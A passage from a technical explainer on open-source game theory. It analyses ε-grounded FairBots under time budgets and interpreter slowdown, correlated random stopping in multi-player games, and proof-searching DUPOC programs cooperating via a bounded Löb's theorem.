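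Python's default limit of about 1,000 nested function calls works as a deadline of this kind. If each level uses one call, about one run in 23,000 exceeds the limit at ε = 0.01, and 37 per cent of runs exceed it at ε = 0.001. When a run exceeds the limit, the program crashes without returning a move.

### Adding a budget and a default of defection

To make sure of answering in time, an author can give the ε-grounded FairBot a time budget and a timeout default:

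```
budgeted_grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return cooperate
    run opponent on the source code of budgeted_grounded_fairbot, for at most n steps
    if the run returned a move: return that move
    otherwise: return defect
```

A budget of 1,000 steps allows about 100 levels if each level takes 10 steps of bookkeeping. With ε = 0.01, each program times out and defects 36.6 per cent of the time, and otherwise cooperates.

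The two real runs use separate random numbers, so one can time out while the other doesn't. Both programs cooperate in 40 per cent of games (0.634 × 0.634). In 46 per cent, one cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 4. In the remaining 13 per cent, both defect.

If *f* is the failure rate, each player averages *f* + 3(1 − *f*) = 3 − 2*f*, which is 2.27 at ε = 0.01 and 2.99 at ε = 0.05. If both programs read the same random numbers at each level, their chains would be equally long and they would fail together. The 0 and 4 outcomes would disappear, but the average would stay at 3 − 2*f*.

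#### Unequal budgets

If A has a much longer budget than B, and B's budget allows *K* levels of simulation, B fails with probability (1 − ε)^*K*. A either cooperates or simulates B, and the simulated B has the same short budget as the real one. When the simulated B times out, A copies its defection, just as a budgeted FairBot with the longer budget copies its opponent's default. So A fails with probability (1 − ε)^(*K* + 1). With ε = 0.01 and *K* = 100, A fails 36.2 per cent of the time and B 36.6 per cent, whether A's budget is twice as long as B's or a million times as long.

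B's author gains nothing by keeping B's budget short. A shorter budget makes B defect more often, but A copies nearly all the extra defections, and B's average payoff is 3 − *f*(2 − 3ε), where *f* is B's failure rate. For any ε below 2/3, lengthening B's budget raises both players' payoffs until B's budget equals A's.

BudgetBot, which allows one second and then defects, fares worse than either program when it plays an ε-grounded FairBot. BudgetBot never stops a chain of simulations at random, so only FairBot's levels, which are every second one, can end the chain before time runs out. If there is time for 100 levels and ε = 0.01, FairBot gets 50 chances to stop. All 50 fail, and BudgetBot defects, with probability 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. FairBot copies the defection when the BudgetBot it simulates times out, so it defects about 60 per cent of the time, even if it has no time budget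 of its own.

#### What stalling now earns

A budgeted FairBot that cooperates by default gives a staller 4 points. Under the random stopping rule, the staller gets 4 only if the FairBot cooperates outright, which happens with probability ε, and 1 whenever the simulation times out. It therefore averages 1 + 3ε points, or 1.15 at ε = 0.05. An unconditional defector gets the same average without stalling.

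Slow but honest opponents score poorly. An unconditional cooperator that exceeds the budget gets a payoff of 3 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.15 at ε = 0.05.

The pair is no longer quite a program equilibrium, because either player could get 3 instead of 3 − 2*f* by switching to a quick unconditional cooperator, which the other program always has time to simulate. But no opponent can average more than 3 as long as ε is within Oesterheld's limit of 2/3, so the most anyone can gain is 2*f*. That is 0.73 points at a failure rate of 36.6 per cent, a strong reason to switch, but only 0.002 points at 0.1 per cent.

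An author could also have the program cooperate after half of all timeouts instead of always defecting. At ε = 0.01 with room for 100 levels, this raises the honest players' average from 2.27 to 2.63, but it gives a staller about 2.5. Raising ε to 0.05 and still defecting after every timeout gives honest players 2.99 and a staller 1.15. Cooperating after half of timeouts does better only against quick defectors, who get 1.03 that way and 1.15 with the higher ε.

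### Choosing ε for a given limit

To keep the failure rate at *p* with room for *K* levels, both authors need

ε = 1 − *p*^(1/*K*).

For *p* = 0.1 per cent, this gives about 0.007 with room for 1,000 levels, 0.067 with room for 100, and 0.5 with room for 10. With room for only 6 levels it gives 0.68, which is above the limit of 2/3, so a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is impossible with a deadline that tight.

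The FairBot's loss to each defector equals ε, while its loss to timeouts shrinks exponentially as ε grows. With room for 100 levels, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 loses 0.04 points per defector and gains 0.72 per honest opponent that uses the same ε. This raises the FairBot's total score unless defectors outnumber honest opponents by more than 18 to 1. Raising ε again, to 0.1, loses another 0.05 per defector and gains only 0.012 per honest opponent, so it raises the total only if honest opponents outnumber defectors by more than about 4 to 1.

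Between these values there is a best one. Suppose a fraction *d* of opponents always defect and the rest are FairBots with the same ε and the same room for *K* levels. The average score is

*d*(1 − ε) + (1 − *d*)(3 − 2(1 − ε)^*K*),

and it peaks where

(1 − ε)^(*K* − 1) = *d* / (2*K*(1 − *d*)).

With *K* = 100 and equal numbers of defectors and FairBots, the best ε is about 0.052. It falls to 0.031 if nine opponents in ten are defectors and rises to 0.073 if one in ten is. A programmer who badly misjudges the mix of opponents will therefore still pick a reasonable value.

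The random draws take little time. With ε = 1/16, a program cooperates outright if it reads four random 0s in a row. It can stop reading at the first 1, so it reads fewer than two bits per level on average. If the deadline leaves room for 100 levels, the program misses it 0.16 per cent of the time.

These calculations assume that both players use the same ε. If A keeps ε at 0.01 and B raises it to 0.05, a chain of 100 levels contains 50 draws at each value and fails to finish 0.99^50 × 0.95^50 = 4.7 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent. Both players gain equally from this drop, but only B loses more to defectors, so each player would prefer the other to raise ε.

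### When every level runs slower than the last

Every level of the chain takes the same time if simulating a program is as fast as running it, as assumed so far. If each program instead runs its opponent through an interpreter with slowdown factor *s*, the slowdowns multiply. The second level takes *s* real steps for each of its own steps, the third takes *s*², and level *k* takes *s*^(*k* − 1).

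A chain reaches level *k* with probability (1 − ε)^(*k* − 1). If each level does *c* steps of work, level *k* adds

*c* × (*s*(1 − ε))^(*k* − 1)

to the expected running time. If *s*(1 − ε) is less than 1, these amounts shrink from one level to the next, and they add up to *c* / (1 − *s*(1 − ε)). If it is 1 or more, they never shrink and the expected running time is infinite. The program still halts with probability 1, because the slowdown doesn't affect the random draws.

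The slowdown affects the average running time a lot, even though the average depth is 1/ε however slow the simulations are. Running time grows exponentially with depth, so rare long chains dominate its average. With *s* = 10 and ε = 0.05, each extra level is 5 per cent less likely to be reached than the one before and takes ten times as long.

The average running time is finite only if ε is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. Even a 10 per cent slowdown requires an ε above 0.09, and a twofold slowdown requires one above 0.5. At *s* = 3, ε must exceed 2/3, where defecting against the program gives a higher payoff than cooperating. So once simulation takes at least three times as long as direct running, no ε gives both a finite expected running time and an equilibrium.

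With a deadline, an infinite average matters less than the number of levels that fit. Take 10 billion steps, with 5 steps of work per level:

| Slowdown factor | Levels that fit | Failure rate at ε = 0.05 | ε needed to fail only 0.1% of the time | Defector then gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 billion | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 30 | 21% | 0.21 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 20 | 36% | 0.29 | 1.88 |
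| 5 | 14 | 49% | 0.39 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 10 | 60% | 0.50 | 2.50 |

More computing power barely helps. If each level of simulation multiplies the running time by ten, a computer a thousand times faster can run only three more levels, which lowers the failure rate from 60 to 51 per cent. To reach 0.1 per cent without changing ε, the program would need 135 levels, or around 10^135 steps.

Unequal budgets also make less difference. In the earlier example, B's budget already limited A to one extra level, and with a tenfold slowdown A needs about ten times B's budget to reach that level.

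A step limit can itself cause the slowdown, because if both programs count steps, each one's interpreter runs inside the other's. The Python version in *A failed solution to open-source game theory* has no step limit and calls the opponent directly, at full speed. An organiser can avoid nested interpreters by giving the language a single instruction that runs a program for at most *n* steps. The underlying machine then counts the steps for every level at once. A limit in seconds also avoids the nesting.

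### Skipping the simulations

Filan suggested to Oesterheld that this back-and-forth was "a little bit wasteful". Two programs that look for a proof of each other's cooperation need only as long as the proof takes, whereas two ε-grounded FairBots take longer the smaller ε is. Oesterheld agreed, saying that with a very low ε the programs repeat the same exchange for a long time with no benefit.

He suggested treating this as a problem for a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions and often simplifies it on the way. A compiler that examined both programs could work out that they will do nothing but call each other until one of the random draws comes up low. It could then replace the calls with three steps:

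1. Draw the number of levels from the geometric distribution.
2. Find out which program the chain ends with, and draw the move that this program makes outright.
3. Apply each program's response to the move below it, level by level, up to the real run.

The first step draws one random number *U* between 0 and 1. The number of levels is ln *U* / ln(1 − ε), rounded up. If ε = 0.01 and *U* = 0.2, the chain has 161 levels. Suppose A cooperates and B defects when they act without simulating, and each otherwise copies the action it simulates. If the chain starts with A, the odd levels are A's, so A cooperates at level 161 and every earlier level copies that. The compiler gets this result without running either program, so no slowdown builds up.

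Even the random draw is unnecessary when two ordinary ε-grounded FairBots play each other. Every chain of simulations ends in cooperation, so the compiler can reduce the whole program to "cooperate".

Cooper and colleagues' programs also choose the depth before simulating anything, but they still run the simulations, because their decisions depend on what arbitrary opponents do. The shortcut of skipping the simulations works only when the compiler recognises the form of the opponent's code.

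#### What the opponent's code must look like

The compiler must find four things in the opponent's program: a random draw that can end the chain, the move that follows it, an instruction to run the other player on the opponent's own source code, and a rule for responding to the result. It must also confirm that nothing else can change the move. Suppose an opponent contains an exact copy of the ε-grounded FairBot, preceded by a line that defects against any program that uses the shortcut. A compiler that looked only for FairBot's lines would cooperate and get 0. Running the opponent instead would have revealed the defection and earned 1 in most games.

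If the compiler fails to recognise an honest FairBot, it runs the simulations as usual and loses only time. Mistaking another program for an honest FairBot is much worse, so the compiler should apply the shortcut only when it has accounted for every line of the program. Filan remarked that this amounts to checking for proofs. Oesterheld agreed, but said it meant checking for a few specific kinds of proof, as existing compilers do, and not a general search. A large neural network has no such lines for the compiler to recognise.

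Filan also considered putting the check into the program itself, which would cooperate if the opponent's source code matched its own or that of the plain ε-grounded FairBot, and otherwise proceed as usual. He saw that extra spaces would defeat this check. One that ignores spaces and variable names would do better, and only one player needs it. If A recognises B as a plain ε-grounded FairBot, A cooperates at once. B then either cooperates outright or simulates A and gets an immediate answer. If B has a time budget, A's check must finish within it, or A becomes another slow cooperator.

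Two programs that both contain such a check may do worse than a pair in which only one does. The check makes each program differ from the plain ε-grounded FairBot, so neither recognises the other unless their programmers anticipated each other's additions. If neither does, they fall back on simulation and repeat the failed check at every level. If the organiser's compiler applies the shortcut instead, both players can submit the plain version, and the compiler has only one pattern to recognise.

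## What goes wrong when a program must simulate more than one other?

When two ε-grounded FairBots play each other, each run starts at most one simulation, so the runs form a chain. A program with two opponents may need to simulate both, so the runs form a tree that can add branches faster than random stopping ends them.

Cooper and colleagues use a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 point, themselves included, and each defector keeps 2 points. Each player gets 3 points if all three cooperate and 2 if all three defect, while a lone defector gets 4. The obvious ε-grounded program for this game cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates both opponents and cooperates only if both cooperate.

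### Two simulations per run

Each run starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε, so it starts 2(1 − ε) on average. At ε = 0.1, this branching process produces an average of 1.8 simulations at the first level below the real run, 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth.

Let *h* be the probability that a run halts. It halts if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations halt, so

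*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

This equation has two solutions, *h* = 1 and *h* = ε/(1 − ε). To see which one applies, let *h*ₜ be the probability that the tree ends within *t* levels of simulation. At ε = 0.1, *h*₀ is 0.1, *h*₁ is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109 and *h*₂ is about 0.1107. The values rise towards the smaller solution, about 0.111, without passing it. The same holds for any ε below 1/2, so a run halts with probability ε/(1 − ε).

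At ε = 0.1, eight runs in nine never halt, and nearly all the runs that halt cooperate outright. A game finishes only if all three real runs halt, which happens about once in 730 games.

| ε | Simulations started per run, on average | Probability that a run halts | Unconditional defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1% | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 11% | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 43% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 3 |
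| 0.6 | 0.8 | 100% | 3.2 |

The last column shows why a large ε is no solution. Against an unconditional defector, the other two programs cooperate only when they do so outright, so the defector averages 2 + 2ε. That is more than the 3 points for cooperating when ε is above 1/2. Only ε = 1/2 gives both certain halting and an equilibrium, and even then the average number of simulations is infinite, because each run starts one new run on average. Filan remarked to Oesterheld that a program with ε above 1/2 isn't really simulating much anyway. Larger groups need an even higher ε for certain halting, at least 2/3 with four players and 8/9 with ten.

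### Simulating one opponent at random

A program can avoid the tree by picking one opponent at random, simulating only that one and copying its move. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in the three-player prisoner's dilemma. Suppose player 1 always defects, and let *p* be the probability that each of the others defects. Player 2 simulates player 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2 and player 3 with the same probability, so

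*p* = (1 − ε)/2 + (1 − ε)*p*/2, which gives *p* = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

At ε = 0.1, the chance *p* that each of the other two players defects in response to Player 1's defection is about 0.82. Player 1 gains 1 point by defecting but loses 1 point for each other player who defects, or 1.64 on average. Defecting doesn't raise Player 1's average score as long as ε is at most 1/3. Cooper and colleagues also mention a circular scheme, in which each player simulates only the next player in the circle.

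Both schemes work because a defection hurts all the other players equally, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues construct another game in which one player does need to know. Players 2 and 3 each either cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 points and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, move 3 points from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 points from player 3 to player 2. If player 1 does nothing and the others cooperate, everyone gets 6 points.

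| What happens | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 6 |
| Player 2 defects and nobody responds | 11 |
| Player 2 defects, and only player 1 or only player 3 retaliates | 8 |
| Player 2 defects, and both retaliate | 5 |
| Player 2 defects, player 3 retaliates, and player 1 punishes player 3 by mistake | 11 |

To deter player 2, players 1 and 3 must both retaliate against it, but player 1 sometimes punishes player 3 instead. Suppose ε = 0.1 and player 2 always defects. Player 3 simulates player 2 and retaliates 90 per cent of the time, so player 2 loses an average of 2.7 points. Player 1 simulates player 2 in 45 per cent of games and rightly takes 3 points from it. But in another 40.5 per cent, player 1 simulates player 3, sees it retaliate, and gives 3 of player 3's points to player 2. Player 1's two effects on player 2's score nearly cancel, and player 2 averages about 8.2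 points, well above 6.

Player 1 could simulate player 2 with a higher probability than it simulates player 3. To deter player 2, the gap between the two probabilities would have to be at least two-thirds. But then player 3 could defect safely, since deterring player 3 requires the same gap in the other direction. Player 1 needs a record of both opponents' moves over several steps, which takes many simulations per run.

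### Making the whole tree stop together

The tree grows out of control because each branch stops only when it draws its own low random number. Cooper and colleagues make all branches stop on the same low number. In their correlated ε-grounded program, all players' programs receive one shared sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each program controls which part of the sequence its simulations read.

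```
correlated_program(opponents, numbers):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    for k = T, T − 1, ..., 1:
        run every player's program, with the first k numbers removed
        add their moves to the record
    return the chosen response to the record
```

*T* is the program's time step. If the first number is below ε, *T* is 0, the record is empty and the program plays its opening move. Otherwise, the program simulates every player, including itself, at every earlier time step. Removing numbers from the front brings the first one below ε closer, so each simulation has a smaller *T* than the run that started it, and the nesting can't go deeper than *T*.

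Suppose ε = 0.1 and the shared numbers begin 0.62, 0.35, 0.91, 0.04, 0.57. Three numbers come before 0.04, so *T* = 3.

```
Round 1: every program reads from 0.04    T = 0, opening moves
Round 2: every program reads from 0.91    T = 1, responds to round 1
Round 3: every program reads from 0.35    T = 2, responds to rounds 1 and 2
Round 4: every program reads from 0.62    T = 3, the real moves
```

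In the game with the punisher, suppose players 2 and 3 cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect. Player 1 does nothing until somebody defects, and then takes points from whoever defected first. Suppose player 2 instead submits a program that defects only when the first number it reads is above 0.9. In round 2 it reads 0.91 and defects. In round 3 player 1 takes points from player 2, and player 3 defects. Both do the same in round 4, which is the real game. Player 1 still punishes the right player, because its record shows that player 2 defected a round before player 3. Player 2's program reads 0.62 in round 4 and cooperates, but still gets 0, while player 1 gets 3 and player 3 gets 14.

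Player 2 can't limit its defections to the real game, because it can't tell a shortened random sequence from a full one. An unconditional defector escapes punishment only when *T* = 0. Its average payoff is 11ε + 5(1 − ε) = 5 + 6ε, which is at most 6 if ε is at most 1/6.

The record works like the history of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove that, for small enough ε, their programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, provided each player gets more than the others could hold that player to as punishment.

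Two related designs rely on a separate shared device. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts the ε-grounded FairBot to players with private information. According to Cooper and colleagues, its randomising device checks how deeply each call is nested and gives all programs at the same depth the same signal to stop. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs must also reveal the probabilities with which they choose moves, whereas Cooper and colleagues' programs observe only single moves. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the players a device that simulates all of them together, and shows that the resulting game is equivalent to a repeated game for any number of players.

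#### Coins that only one player can see

Each program also has a private random sequence. If player 2's program used numbers from this sequence to choose its moves, a simulation of it would no longer match how it plays in the real game. Cooper and colleagues therefore make each simulation return a special mark instead of a move if the program reads its private numbers. The other programs can then punish the mark as they would a defection. No algorithm can determine in general whether a program's output depends on its private numbers, but an interpreter can easily detect whether the program reads them.

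Filan objected that a player might consider its private randomness nobody else's business. Oesterheld agreed that this was reasonable and that some games may not need the rule. He gave the example of a thief who picks one of 20 targets at random, where the others can defend themselves only if they can predict the choice. But a player who must choose a password has a good reason to keep the draw private.

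### When the programs halt

Cooper and colleagues prove that any number of correlated ε-grounded programs halt against each other with probability 1, even if their values of ε differ, as long as all are above zero. The shared sequence eventually contains a number below the smallest ε, and every program stops there at the latest. For example, if two programs have ε values of 0.1 and 0.05 and the shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.07, 0.91, 0.04, their own ε values put one program at time step 1 and the other at time step 3, but no simulation goes past 0.04.

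In the two-player game, an ε-grounded FairBot could end the regress even against a naive FairBot. Here a program with ε = 0 would search the sequence forever for a number below zero. However, one player can submit a different kind of program, and all the programs still halt if it meets these conditions:

- It doesn't simulate itself in the current game.
- It passes on the shared sequence with at most some fixed count of numbers removed from the front.
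- It starts only finitely many simulations directly, and halts if they all do.
- It doesn't feed its simulations sequences that have no chance of occurring, such as 0.5 repeated forever, which would keep the others waiting for a low number that never comes.

A three-player naive FairBot that passes the sequence on unchanged meets all of these. The limit on removed numbers matters because a program that removes several at a time can skip the low number that would have ended the tree. A program that removes at most two cannot skip all of three low numbers in a row, and such a run eventually occurs.

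### How many simulations there are

The tree of simulations is now finite, but it can be enormous. In a game with three players, a run at time step 0 starts no others, so the total is 1. A run at time step 1 starts three runs at time step 0, for a total of 4 including itself. A run at time step 2 starts three runs at each earlier time step, so the total is 1 + 3 × (1 + 4) = 16, and at time step 3 it is 1 + 3 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 64. With *n* players, the total at time step *T* is (*n* + 1)^*T*, so a real run at that time step starts (*n* + 1)^*T* − 1 simulations, directly or indirectly.

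Nearly all of these simulations are repeats, because each program always gives the same output for the same part of the sequence, and there are only *n* programs and *T* shortened sequences. Storing each result in a table (memoization) reduces the work to *nT* simulations.

| Time step *T* | Simulations if nothing is stored | Distinct simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,048,575 | 30 |
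| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 60 |

Without the table of stored results, the average number of simulations is infinite if (*n* + 1)(1 − ε) is 1 or more, which for three players means any ε up to 3/4. This fits Cooper and colleagues' theorem that the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have an ε below 1/2. Their condition is narrower because their proof uses only a doubling at each time step, while the full count quadruples. They also prove that with the table, the expected time is finite and grows no faster than a power of 1/ε, provided that each program's response to the record is quick to compute. At ε = 0.1 the average time step is 9, so three players need 27 distinct simulations on average.

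If the deadline allows a billion simulations, a program that stores nothing can finish at time step 14 but not at 15. It misses the deadline 21 per cent of the time with ε = 0.1 and 86 per cent of the time with ε = 0.01. A program that stores results in a table almost never misses it. But the table must also cover the simulations that other players' programs start, so it belongs in the interpreter that runs all the programs rather than in any one of them.

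### Without shared random numbers

If the organiser doesn't supply a shared sequence, each program can draw its own and pass shortened copies of it to every program it simulates. A program that does this is called an uncorrelated ε-grounded program. All the simulations within one real run still read the same numbers, so the tree of simulations ends, and the results on halting and running time still hold.

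But the real runs now use different numbers. Oesterheld illustrated the consequence to Filan with a third player called Alice. In one player's simulations, Alice defects and both others start punishing her. In the other player's simulations, everyone cooperates. In the real game, the first player then punishes Alice without the second, who sees nothing to punish.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does. One lawyer can't stop a defector, because the pirate who hired the lawyer ends up with no money to pay. With shared numbers, both of the other pirates detect a defection in the same games and hire lawyers together. An unconditional defector then averages 14ε +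 9(1 − ε) = 9 + 5ε, so cooperating is at least as good if ε is at most 1/5.

With separate numbers, pirate 1 can gain by defecting some of the time. It does this best by not varying its behaviour between time steps, since the others simulate many steps and would probably catch at least one defection. Pirate 1's program therefore bases its choice on the number just after the first one below ε, which is 0.57 in the earlier sequence. Shortening the sequence never removes that number, so every simulation of pirate 1 within the same tree makes the same choice.

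Suppose pirate 1 defects when this number is below 0.75, and ε is tiny. Then each of the other pirates detects a defection with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does.

- With probability 9/16, both hire lawyers and pirate 1 gets 9.
- With probability 7/16, at most one does. Pirate 1 then gets 14 by defecting and 10 by cooperating, an average of 13.

The overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others defected instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 would still average about 10.66, because the rules let pirate 1 keep 14 even when others defect too.

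#### Which agreements survive

Cooper and colleagues prove that no other simulating programs can make the pirates' agreement hold without shared numbers, as long as the programs use each other's code only by running it and don't threaten to loop forever. The proof relies on the fact that if a pirate defects only in runs that reach a certain simulation depth, an opponent can detect this only in a run that goes at least one level deeper.

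Let *d* be the greatest depth that pirate 1's run reaches at least three-quarters of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects at depth *d* or more. Lawyers deter this only if pirate 2's run reaches depth *d* + 1 at least three-quarters of the time. Pirate 2 could then defect at depth *d* + 1 or more. To deter that, pirate 1's run would have to reach depth *d* + 2 at least three-quarters of the time, which is impossible because *d* is the greatest depth it reaches that often.

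Some two-player agreements fail too. Suppose that in the earlier game, where player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2 to be doubled, a greedy player 2 keeps all $6 instead of returning $2. The players agree that player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4, leaving player 2 with $2. If player 2 is greedy with probability *q*, player 1 detects it and keeps the money with a probability of about *q*, so player 2 averages about (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*). At *q* = 1/4 this is $2.25, which is more than the $2 player 2 gets by complying, so the agreement fails.

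A different pair of programs can sustain it. Player 2 submits a program that always returns $4. Player 1 simulates player 2 twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both simulations return $4. A greedy player 2 would average (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which never exceeds $2. The two simulations cause no branching, because player 2's program simulates nobody. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) also finds that simulation becomes less useful when the simulated player's draws are unpredictable. It then no longer improves the outcome for both players in every game of trust.

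Shared numbers are unnecessary if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's move. Cooper and colleagues call such payoffs additively separable, and prove that the uncorrelated programs can then sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, again provided each gets more than under punishment. In these games the average payoff is the same whether two punishments fall in the same game or in different ones. The money version of the prisoner's dilemma has this form, since each player either gives the other $3 or takes $1. The game with the punisher does too. If player 2 always defects in that game, it gains 5 points but loses 3 to each of the others with probability 1 − ε each, so the limit on ε is 1/6, the same as with shared numbers.

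### How much the authors must agree on

The two-player ε-grounded FairBot works without agreement on ε or on random numbers. Filan worried that the newer programs do need such agreement, because there are many public sources of random numbers and many ways to turn them into a stopping rule. In his 2026 answer, Oesterheld called this a drawback of the newer programs. They match a repeated game exactly only if everyone uses the same ε and the same sequence of random numbers. With slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but it becomes hard to say what they are playing.

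Different values of ε can also break an agreement that each value would support on its own. In the game with the punisher, suppose player 1 uses 0.1, player 3 uses 0.05, and player 2 always defects. Player 1's record begins with a run in which everyone reads a number below 0.1. Half the time that number is above 0.05, so player 3's program is past its opening move, has already simulated player 2's defection, and retaliates. Player 1 then sees both opponents defect in the first round of the record and can't tell who started it.

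If player 1 tosses a coin in such cases, the punishments cancel out on average. Player 2 then loses only 1.35 points to player 1 and 2.85 to player 3. The total of 4.2 is less than the 5 points it gains by defecting, so it averages 6.8 instead of 6. If player 1 uses an ε of 0.05 and player 3 uses 0.1, the first round of the record contains only opening moves, player 1 always identifies the defector, and player 2 averages 5.45. An author whose program has to assign blame should therefore choose an ε no larger than anyone else's.

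During the interview, Oesterheld said that programs using different public sequences would halt where both sequences gave the signal. He corrected this in a note to the transcript. Such programs are in the uncorrelated case, where each halts by its own sequence and the real moves are independent. Using different sequences therefore does no harm in additively separable games, but it would prevent the pirates from reaching their agreement.

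The players can also create shared numbers themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a random string of *k* bits, called a seed, in their program. The programs combine all the seeds bit by bit and use the result to generate a sequence. One randomly chosen seed is enough to make the combination random, so no player gains by choosing theirs differently. But because the number of seeds is finite, there is a largest possible time step, and a program that identified it could safely defect there, since it could not be in a simulation. Finding that step would mean checking up to 2^*k* sequences, and the possible gain shrinks as *k* grows.

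With seeds, the programs again depend partly on each other's text, since each has to find the others' seeds in their source code. The players must also commit to their seeds before they see anyone else's. Otherwise the last player to choose could pick a seed that puts the real game at time step 0, where the others open by cooperating, and defect without risk.

Even if the programs use the same ε and the same sequence, their authors have to choose the same agreement. Oesterheld told Filan that he had mixed feelings about results that allow so many equilibria, because they include very bad outcomes for some players. Filan added that the more equilibria there are, the less likely the players are to settle on the same one. If two authors intend different divisions of the gains, each program may treat the other's opening move as a defection and begin to punish it.

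## Does searching for proofs of limited length avoid the problem?

Time budgets, countdowns and random stopping all keep the nested simulations and only change when they end. A program can also avoid running its opponent altogether and look for a proof of what the opponent will do. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", works like this:

```
dupoc(opponent), with length limit k:
    for every text of at most k characters:
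        if the text proves that opponent cooperates with dupoc: return cooperate
    return defect
```

The proofs follow a proof system, a fixed set of axioms and rules that lets a computer check every step. Critch and colleagues use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, or an extension of it. Such a system can describe programs in any language by encoding them as numbers. The search always ends because only finitely many texts have at most *k* characters.

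If the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, so it never gets 0 and no opponent gets more than 3. A staller gets 1 however long it counts, because there is no proof that it cooperates.

DUPOC can also handle slow opponents, such as one that counts to a million and then cooperates. A proof can use a general argument that a counter that keeps going up by one reaches its target, so it doesn't have to go through the whole count as a simulation does. If the opponent counts to a billion instead, the simulation takes 1,000 times as long, while the target number in the proof gets three digits longer.

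### Why two DUPOCs cooperate

Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other does. This requirement resembles the regress, with proofs about proofs in place of simulations inside simulations. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, and around 95 per cent guessed that the searches would run out and both would defect.

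The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. A consistent proof system therefore cannot prove that conditional for every P, because if it could prove it for "1 = 2", it could also prove that 1 = 2.

For two DUPOCs, let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, each program finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The proof system can verify this conditional from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Ignoring length limits, the argument behind the theorem has five steps when applied to this case.

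1. Write a sentence S that says: "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate." A sentence can refer to itself in much the same way as a quine reproduces its own code.
2. Suppose S has a proof. Checking that proof line by line gives a second proof, which shows that S has a proof. Combined with S itself, this proves that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program finds this last proof and cooperates. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate.
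4. That is exactly what S says, so steps 1 to 3 are a proof of S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

These steps don't run either program's search. A simulation of B has to go through everything B does, including B's simulation of A, whereas a proof about B can just state what B does if it finds a certain text.

The argument also shows which outcome occurs, something the code of two naive FairBots does not determine. Two DUPOCs can defect only if no proof of cooperation fits within their length limits, and such a proof does fit if the limits are large enough.

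Critch and colleagues admit that S is hard to relate to the programs. They ask whether a proof could refer to itself more directly: this is a proof that both programs cooperate, so such a proof exists, and therefore both cooperate.

### What a length limit changes

Barasz and colleagues studied programs that search for proofs without any limit. No computer can run such a program reliably, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop. It makes four assumptions about the proof system:

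- It can describe any computation.
- It can write a number *k* in about log *k* characters, as ordinary decimal or binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations.
- It can check its own proofs at a limited cost. If a proof has *n* characters, the system can prove that it is valid in at most E(*n*) characters, for some fixed function E.

Critch and colleagues take E(*n*) to be proportional to *n*, which gives the following theorem. Let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let f(*k*) be a length limit that grows faster than log *k*. Suppose the system can prove, for all *k* above some point, that if p(*k*) has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters, then p(*k*) is true. Then p(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold, and the system can prove this.

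For two DUPOCs, p(*k*) is the statement that DUPOC with limit *k* cooperates with a copy of itself, and f(*k*) is *k*. It follows that the two cooperate for all large enough *k*.

Raising the length limit *k* helps because the proof barely gets longer as *k* grows. The argument is the same for every *k*, and only the digits of *k* change. With simulation, raising both budgets never helps, because each program's running time grows along with its budget.

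Suppose, for illustration, that the proof takes a million characters plus 100 for each binary digit of *k*, and that a budgeted FairBot uses 10 steps for bookkeeping and defects if it times out.

| Limit for both programs | Characters the proof needs | Two DUPOCs | Steps needed to see the other FairBot's answer | Two budgeted FairBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1,001,900 | both defect | 500,010 | both defect |
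| 2 million | 1,002,100 | both cooperate | 2,000,010 | both defect |
| 1 billion | 1,003,000 | both cooperate | 1,000,000,010 | both defect |

#### Unequal limits

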